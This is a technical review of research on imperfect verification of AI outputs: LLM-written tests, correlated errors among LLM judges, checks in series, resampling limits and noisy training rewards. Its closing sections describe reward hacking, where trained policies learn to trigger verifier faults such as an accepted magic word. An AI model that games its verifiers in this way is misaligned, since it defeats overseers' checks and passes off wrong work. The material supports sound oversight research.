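In that study, the models wrote tests from the problem's description. A model that reads its finished code first can copy the code's mistakes into the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than the rate for tests written independently.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gave models buggy programs and asked for tests. On average, only 2.98% of the tests exposed the bug by failing on the buggy version and passing on the corrected one. The models also wrote many more tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one than they did when given the corrected code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty text comparison that returned false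 where the correct program returned true. The model treated this result as intended and wrote a test requiring false.

Better inputs don't solve the problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger faults, along with a description of the intended behaviour. The resulting test suites still caught at most about 30% of the faults. A correct expected output for one of those inputs would expose the fault, so wrong expected outputs probably explain many of the misses.

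Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, can't reveal this kind of error either, because a test can run every line and still check for the wrong result, as in the list example.

### Agents that stop when their own tests pass

These weaknesses matter more when a coding agent decides for itself when a job is finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 series of 20 programming requests each, drawn from the histories of real projects. The agents could write and run their own tests. After every request, hidden tests based on the developers' work checked the code, but the agents were not told the results and continued from the code as they had left it.

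Agents met 66% to 84% of individual requests, depending on the model, but on average only 51% of the series of requests ended with code that passed every hidden test. Agents submitted work once their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. They failed about twice as often on requests that started from broken code as on those that started from clean code.

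A shared misreading explains only part of this. For nine of the ten models, the most common mistake was breaking something the current request hadn't asked them to change, which can happen when an agent understands the request but doesn't test the rest of the program.

Cuadron and Gupta then added an outside check. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of series completed rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the gain came from the outside verdict rather than the extra attempt. In further tests on two of the models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

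## Several verifiers that share errors

A developer who doesn't trust one outside verifier can use several. They can vote, so that an answer passes if most accept it, or work in series, so that it passes only if all accept it. Both methods work well when the verifiers err independently. Nine independent verifiers that are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 90% of the time, and larger panels do better. Three independent verifiers in series that each accept 20% of wrong answers let through only 0.8% of them.

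How much of this benefit survives depends on how many errors the verifiers share.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

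On Helm, average agreement was 60%. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, average agreement was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance.

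Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A user who picked one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

The researchers used a regression to estimate which features go with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the Helm regression predicts 13.5 points more agreement, compared with 5.0 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. In a smaller dataset, in which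 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, more accurate models also had more closely correlated errors.

This is a problem for anyone choosing verifiers, because the most accurate models are the most likely to share errors. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the pattern, though. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

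Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a strong model's answers as the answer key. Suppose this judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on the other 40. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions the judge misses, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. Suppose a stronger model is right on the judge's 80 and on 10 more, and shares 6 errors with the judge on the last 10. It scores 86 instead of 90, because the judge marks the 10 extra correct answers as wrong and the 6 shared errors as right. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones.

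Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that had no key and marked free-text answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects. All the models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers each model's accuracy and a measure of how alike any two models were. The measure, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

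CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they answered independently, both would be right on 49% of the questions and both would give the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options instead of only its chosen answer.

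Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). Part of the correlation between similarity and score arises because strong judges resemble other strong models, which deserve high scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

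Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. Shared false beliefs would produce the same result. In either case, the score partly measures how much a model resembles its judge.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

To describe a whole panel, researchers often convert the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of effective votes. Give each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. If each judge's errors have variance v and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average over n judges has variance

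(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average over m independent judges has variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are worth nine independent votes if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and one vote if ρ is 1. They are worth two votes if ρ is about 0.44. As a panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1 / ρ, so at this correlation even a very large panel would be worth less than 2.3 votes.

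*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

Kohli defines ρ as the average correlation over the 36 pairs of judges. It was 0.39 in the main test, which gives 2.18 effective votes, rounded to "two" in the title. Two other tests of reasoning about sentences gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes. A test in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies had a correlation of 0.44 and gave 1.99. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, but a calculation without that assumption still gave 2.16 for the main test.

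The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 29 of 319 items, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently.

Errors can also correlate because some items are hard for every judge. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which the human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of it. But an item can be hard for models and easy for people, so the test doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause. The cause hardly matters to a user, because the judges' errors are correlated either way.

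Ambiguity can't account for most of the loss, though many of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Even on the 179 of the 1,000 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes. Established methods of weighting the votes that were stable enough to rely on closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

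Estimates for other panels differ somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 votes, and finds that changing the model family doesn't eliminate shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check labels for product data, finds that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. Family mattered more there, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

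The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its judges, so a panel with few effective votes can be worth using. Kohli's comparison also favors single judges, because it uses the best one, and identifying that judge requires the correct labels. Most users have to pick a judge without those labels and may do worse than the panel.

The number of effective votes is also a poor guide to what a new kind of check would add. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) studied panels that judge code and replaced one vote with evidence from running tests. The number of effective votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin, the only ones that replacing a single vote can change.

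### Checks in series

Requiring every verifier to accept an answer seems safer than taking a vote, because each added check can only remove wrong answers. If the checks are conditionally independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the same likelihood ratio. Han analyzed the case where some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others.

Let α be the probability that a particular wrong answer passes one check. It varies from answer to answer, and its average over the generator's wrong answers is the false acceptance rate. Han assumes that, for any given answer, the checks are independent, so a wrong answer passes k of them with probability αᵏ. The share of all wrong answers that pass k checks is therefore

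m_k = average of αᵏ

Statisticians call this the k-th moment of α. Suppose for now that the verifiers accept every correct answer, and let p₀ be the share of the generator's answers that are correct. Putting acceptance rates of 1 and m_k into the formula for precision of acceptance gives the reliability of an answer that passes k checks:

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)·m_k)

If α is the same for every wrong answer, m_k is αᵏ and shrinks exponentially. If α varies, m_k shrinks more slowly, because each check removes a larger share of the wrong answers with low α and leaves more of those with high α. Suppose a generator makes 100,000 errors, of which 75,000 each pass a check 10% of the time and 25,000 each pass 90% of the time. The average false acceptance rate is 30%.

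| | Errors that pass 10% of the time | Errors that pass 90% of the time | Share of remaining errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 75,000 | 25,000 | |
| After one check | 7,500 | 22,500 | 30% |
| After two checks | 750 | 20,250 | 70% |
| After three checks | 75 | 18,225 | 87% |

The verifier is no worse at the third check than at the first, but nearly all the errors left by then are ones it usually misses. After three checks, 18,300 errors remain, compared with the 2,700 expected if the checks were independent.

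Han's main example also has an average false acceptance rate of 30%, but α varies smoothly, following a beta distribution. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, and half of the generator's answers are correct.

| Checks passed | Reliability if independent | Reliability with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
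| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns start at the same value, so a single check does not reveal the problem. By the tenth check, the verifier accepts 86% of the wrong answers that reach it. The ten checks remove about as many errors as 3.3 independent ones would. Reaching 99.9% reliability in this example would take about 65 checks, compared with six if the checks were independent.

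Correlation alone doesn't determine how often wrong answers pass every check. Suppose nine verifiers each accept 20% of wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.44 between any two. If the correlation arises because all nine give identical verdicts on 44% of the wrong answers and judge the rest independently, they unanimously accept about 8.8% of wrong answers. If instead the chance of acceptance varies from one wrong answer to another, following a beta distribution, and the verifiers judge each answer independently given that chance, they unanimously accept about 2.6%. Treating the panel as two independent verifiers would predict 4%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

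The worst case is a blind spot, where α is 1 or very close to it. If a share s of the wrong answers always passes, m_k can never fall below s, and reliability can never exceed

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)·s)

If half of the generator's answers are correct and 5% of its wrong answers pass every verifier, the probability that an answer accepted by every verifier is correct is at most 0.5 / 0.525, or 95.2%. If 60% of the generator's answers are correct, the limit is 96.8%. In both cases, the combined likelihood ratio of the acceptances is at most 20, however many there are.

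Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, so extra checks can lower reliability. In another of Han's examples, wrong answers behave as in the table above, and a single check accepts 67% of correct answers, with some more likely to pass than others. Five checks in series accept 18% of correct answers and 4.9% of wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 78.7% of the time. Twenty checks accept about 1.0% of correct answers and 0.6% of wrong ones, and reliability drops to 62.3%. This happens because correct answers that almost always pass are rarer in this example than wrong answers that almost always pass, so a long series of checks removes correct answers faster.

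Generating a new answer after each rejection doesn't change the ratio between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, so by Han's formula the system with twenty checks would still return a wrong answer 38% of the time. This seems to contradict his claim that false rejections slow such a system but don't make it less reliable.

Han has tested the theory only on synthetic data that he generated from the same kind of model. His estimates recovered the values he had put in, which supports the method but doesn't show that real verifiers behave this way. The theory also gives each wrong answer a single α, which suits repeated calls to one verifier or a group of very similar ones. Verifiers that differ would each need their own α for every answer. Han advises changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more similar checks, and estimating the correlation from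 logged verdicts could show when to switch.

### When more votes accept more wrong answers

When an answer must pass every check in a series, adding a check never lets more wrong answers through, but adding judges to a majority vote can. Voting makes a wrong answer more likely to pass if it convinces more than half of judges, and less likely if it convinces fewer than half. For example, if a wrong answer convinces 60% of judges, a single random judge accepts it 60% of the time, but a majority of nine random judges accepts it 73% of the time. If it convinces only 30% of judges, the majority accepts it 10% of the time.

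Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the overall effect using published verdicts from eight language model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine calls had these effects.

| | One call | Majority of nine calls |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
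| Likelihood ratio | 1.84 | 1.79 |

Iyengar shows that, for a given question, extra calls lower the precision of acceptance exactly when they raise the acceptance rate by a larger factor for wrong answers than for correct ones. Over the whole set, the rate rose by a factor of 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for correct ones. Shared errors explain this result, because a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

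The drop in precision is small. For a generator that is right 60% of the time, these rates would lower precision from about 73.4% to 72.8%. Precision calculated separately for each question fell on 61% of questions, but the average stayed at about 0.72. The main practical loss is eight extra calls that bring no benefit.

On GPQA's science questions, voting worked much better. The majority of nine accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct answers than a single call did. Average precision per question rose from 0.569 to 0.638. Voting among the same judges can therefore help on one kind of question and not on another, depending on whether most of them accept the typical wrong answer.

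### Evidence that verifiers differ

Some recent studies seem to show much more diversity in verifiers' errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check research reports and the work of coding agents against single requirements, such as whether an agent had followed a project rule. Human annotators labelled all 2,458 cases. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had an average overlap of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. The researchers conclude that even verifiers with similar scores are not interchangeable.

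Peng and colleagues also had individual models vote repeatedly on the same case. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes, and the errors that remained were those a model makes consistently. A second model could correct some of these if its errors differ from the first model's as much as the overlap figures suggest.

However, the overlap is low partly because the verifiers make few errors. Peng and colleagues don't give a formula for overlap, but it may be the number of cases that both verifiers get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. In that case, if each verifier is wrong on 8% of the research cases, which roughly fits their scores, independent errors would overlap by about 4%. An overlap of 16.1% would be four times as high and correspond to an error correlation of about 0.21. If overlap instead means the share of one verifier's errors that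 the other repeats, the correlation would be about 0.09. Nine verifiers with correlations in this range would be worth between three and five effective votes. That is better than Kohli's panel, but the tasks and models differ too much to show that newer verifiers are more independent.

The overlap also combines two kinds of error, rejecting requirements that the work meets and accepting ones that it doesn't. Because these errors occur on different requirements, a strict verifier and a lenient one will rarely be wrong on the same case. In coding, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often enforced conditions that didn't apply, while the other two models sometimes overlooked missing steps. Only 145 of the 843 coding requirements were unmet, so the 20.6% may reveal little about how often the verifiers accept the same bad work.

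Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges of database queries that GPT-4o-mini had written for 800 questions. Each judge scored how likely a query was to be correct, and a query counted as correct if it returned the same result as a human-written one. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.43, which Richardson takes as evidence that they make different errors. GPT-4o gave a random correct query a higher score than a random wrong one with probability 0.77, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with probability 0.78. Combining their scores raised this probability to 0.82.

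But accurate judges' scores correlate even when their errors are independent, because both judges are often right. Suppose each judge's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct queries and one for wrong ones. If their errors were independent, two judges this accurate would have a score correlation of about 0.21. The observed 0.43 implies a correlation of about 0.28 within each group of queries. This simple model predicts that combining the judges would give about 0.82, as Richardson found, while independent errors would give about 0.85. The judges therefore share some errors, but not enough to make the second one redundant.

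Richardson also obtained the two judges' scores differently, taking GPT-4o's from the probability of its first word and asking Claude for a number between 0 and 100. This difference could lower the correlation between the scores even if the judges share the same errors.

Treating correlation between judges' scores as correlation between their errors can also make a panel look worse than it is. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts score correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 into the limit 1 / ρ and concludes that even a very large panel would be worth only about 2.0 or 1.4 independent votes. Some of that correlation probably comes from judges correctly recognising the same good answers, so the true limits may be higher.

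### Comparing the measures

The table compares the main results with the values expected if errors were independent. In the last column, the value for Peng and colleagues is based on error rates of 8% and 13% and the assumption that overlap means shared errors divided by all errors.

| Source | Measure | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong (Helm) | 60% | 33%, if wrong options are equally tempting |
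| Kohli | Correlation between judges' errors over all items | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0 |
| Peng and colleagues | Overlap between verifiers' errors | 16.1% and 20.6% | about 4% and 7% |
| Richardson | Correlation between judges' scores | 0.43 | about 0.21 |

Kohli's 0.44 and Richardson's 0.43 are almost equal but don't indicate the same degree of dependence. We also can't convert Kim and colleagues' 60% into effective votes, because it covers only the questions that both models get wrong and doesn't show how many such questions there are.

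For example, suppose a generator and a verifier are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the verifier accepts only answers that match its own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions. If they also give the same wrong answer on all of those questions, Kim and colleagues' measure is 100%, but the error correlation is 0. The verifier then accepts about 10 of the generator's 100 wrong answers.

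Now suppose both models are wrong on the same 100 questions but never give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' measure is 0% and the error correlation is 1, yet the verifier rejects all 100 wrong answers. How well the verifier works here depends on how often both models give the same wrong answer, which neither measure alone shows.

For a panel that only accepts or rejects, the most useful figure is how often a second verifier accepts the wrong answers that the first has accepted. If both have a false acceptance rate f, and their verdicts on wrong answers have correlation ρ, this is

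f + ρ(1 − f)

If f is 20% and ρ is 0.44, the second verifier accepts 55% of the wrong answers that pass the first. If it also accepts 95% of the correct answers that pass the first, its likelihood ratio is 1.7, compared with 4.75 if the two verifiers were conditionally independent. Kohli calculates ρ from all items, which can be misleading here because it includes errors on correct answers.

*JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often judges without reference material miss the same deliberately corrupted facts. Where the risk of a shared miss is high, it sends the claim to be checked against outside evidence instead of relying on the judges' acceptance.

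## Searching and training against an imperfect verifier

Many systems generate new answers until the verifier accepts one, a method known as resampling. Developers also use the verifier's verdicts as rewards in training. Both methods favour whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers, so a false acceptance rate that is tolerable when judging a single answer can become a serious problem.

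### The limit on resampling

As before, p is the generator's accuracy, and t and f are the verifier's acceptance rates on correct and wrong answers. Each attempt yields an accepted correct answer with probability p·t and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)·f, so the verifier accepts an answer with probability s = p·t + (1 − p)·f. With probability 1 − s, it rejects the answer and the system tries again.

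If attempts at a question are independent, the system returns a correct answer on attempt k with probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹·p·t. Adding this up over N attempts gives

chance of returning a correct answer = (p·t / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

This is the precision of acceptance for a single answer. Extra attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct. Iyengar proves the formula and shows that the limit is the same if the system generates all its answers first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random.

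Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. However large the budget, accuracy cannot exceed 83.3% for a generator that is right 20% of the time, or 96.8% for one that is right 60% of the time. The table shows how the weaker generator approaches its limit.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 76.0% |
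| 5 | 62.2% | 12.4% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 83.0% | 16.6% | 0.4% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% |

With one attempt, the user receives a wrong answer to 4 questions in 100, which may be acceptable. With unlimited attempts, that rises to almost 17, because every rejection leads to another attempt, which may produce an error that passes. A model that is right 85% of the time on a single unchecked attempt would answer more questions correctly than this system, however many attempts the system is allowed.

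False rejections also lower the limit. If the verifier accepted only half of the correct answers, the weaker generator's limit would fall from 83.3% to 71.4%. False rejections leave the limit unchanged only when f is zero, though they still make the search take longer.

### Later attempts are less reliable

The calculation uses the same p for every question. In a real set of questions, the easy ones tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Checks in series select for hard-to-catch errors in a similar way.

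In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of the limit and of this effect. They used the programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP, with each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and an extended version with many more tests as the ground truth. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

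In these experiments, a weaker model's accepted programs were more often wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts of their own.

Stroebl and colleagues also describe a simple model of the process, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. For 1,000 problems, these values give the following results.

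| Attempt | Problems still open | Share of them that are hard | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 117 | more than 99% | 16 | 25 |

By the third attempt, the tests accept more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, the user should not run the system at all.

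Stopping early also worked best in the experiments with real programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. With smaller penalties, the Code Llama models could benefit from many more attempts, because the reliability of their accepted programs fell slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between the two model families.

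The exact rates depend on the extended tests, which are also an imperfect anchor. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP problems on which the extended tests rejected every program that had passed the original tests. They argue that any errors the extended tests still miss would only widen the gaps between models. But the extended tests could also reject correct programs. *Checking the Checkers* cites an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The inspection found that only about half of these programs were wrong.

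A language model used as a verifier also rejects correct answers more often when the questions are hard. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers often worked out their own solution for comparison, and that solution was more often wrong on hard problems. It contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on those problems. So t may be low as well as p on the questions that resampling reaches last.

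### Stricter verdicts and higher scores

A developer can raise the limit by making the verifier stricter, but the best level of strictness depends on how many attempts the agent gets. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of software issues with one unchecked attempt. Requiring a verifier score above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. His planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

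Another option is to return the highest-scoring answer instead of any answer that passes. The limit then depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct, which may be higher or lower than the average precision of accepted answers. For 4 to 64 attempts on MATH-500, selection by a score that combined many weak verifiers gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by language model judges. On GPQA, the combined score gave only about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%. Wrong answers on GPQA apparently received the highest combined scores often enough to make this more elaborate method worse.

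### Two ways to count false acceptances

Later work seems to conflict with the finding that weaker models produce more false acceptances. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers in mathematics but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's wrong answers on GSM8K and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's.

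Iyengar's HumanEval result comes from the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. He presents it as a replication of their finding, although his trend runs in the opposite direction. The two analyses use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar, like the other two studies, measured the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

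Both trends can hold at once. The table uses Iyengar's two false acceptance rates and assumes that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept all correct programs.

| Of 10,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong and accepted | 135 | 310 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 1.5% | 31% |
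| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

The tests are about 21 times as likely to accept a wrong program from the strong model as one from the weaker model, but the strong model's odds of writing a correct program are 81 times as high. Its accepted programs are therefore more likely to be correct. They would be less likely to be correct only if the false acceptance rate rose by a larger factor than the odds.

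The rise in the false acceptance rate still matters to a developer who replaces the generator but keeps the verifier, because the rate measured on the old generator may be far lower than the rate on the new one.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that stronger models' errors are harder to catch because these models carry an early mistake consistently through an otherwise sound solution, whereas weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious slips. They used a language model to classify the errors and found fewer surface errors as the generators improved. They compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, which reduces the chance that the difference comes from harder questions.

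As a result, verification helps strong generators less. On a set of 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B, but the gap fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. A weaker generator can therefore come close to a somewhat stronger one, which gives more reason for optimism than the earlier work did, though the limit remains. With strong generators, GPT-4o improved the results little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, so using a better verifier didn't solve the problem either.

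If a verifier gives scores, adjusting its threshold for each generator may be enough to stop it from accepting a larger model's errors more often. Iyengar used 19 models to score wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the 70B model's errors more often. When he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did, about as many as expected by chance. Resetting the thresholds requires a sample of answers already known to be correct. It isn't possible for a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because there is no threshold.

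### Random errors in a reward

In reinforcement learning, an accepted answer typically gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. If the verifier's errors are random, correct answers get t on average and wrong ones get f. The model learns from the difference, t − f. At t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so training should still move in the right direction, only more slowly. If t and f are equal, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if f is larger, wrong answers get the higher average reward.

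Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how to correct for random errors. Let r be the verifier's reward of 1 or 0. The corrected reward is

(r − f) / (t − f)

With the same rates, an accepted answer now earns 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.143, and a rejected one earns −0.2 / 0.7, or −0.286. On average, a correct answer earns 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

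The correction works poorly when t and f are close. At t = 0.55 and f = 0.50, an accepted answer gets a reward of 10 and a rejected one gets −10. The average reward is still 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, but individual rewards vary so much that training may become unstable.

Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which needs only t. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − t and rejected answers a weight of −t. In the first example these weights are 0.1 and −0.9, so correct answers get an average weight of 0 and wrong ones get −0.7. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, correct answers become more likely.

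To estimate t, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model and count how many it judges correct. The correction therefore relies on that model as a second anchor. They report results close to those of training without noise in mathematics experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error even without correction. In *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although t − f was then 0.4 and the simple theory predicts only slower learning. A positive t − f therefore does not guarantee that training will succeed.

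### Errors that training can exploit

The corrections assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier's errors can depend on an answer's content, in which case the formulas correct only for the average error rate and leave some bias. They report that both methods still helped in tests that broke the assumption, but a policy that learns to trigger the verifier's errors is a harder problem.

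Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts any answer with some irrelevant feature. A model is right 30% of the time, and 2% of its answers have the feature, whether they are right or wrong. The verifier's false acceptance rate is therefore only 2%. But answers with the feature always earn the reward, while the others earn it 30% of the time, so training makes the feature more common. Once every answer has it, the false acceptance rate is 100%. A correction based on the original 2% rate would hardly change the rewards.

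*Checking the Checkers* describes an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues that follows this pattern. When the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, the model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean verifier. The model did not exploit the fault when it worked only half the time.

An imperfect verifier doesn't always lead to exploitation. In another case from the same survey, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems barely changed. Developers usually can't observe exploitation directly, because they can't measure each answer's true reward exactly.

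In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that has such a measure. A list of rules allows or blocks a software agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A model has to explain the decision by citing features. Its true score goes up when it cites features that matter and down when it cites irrelevant ones.

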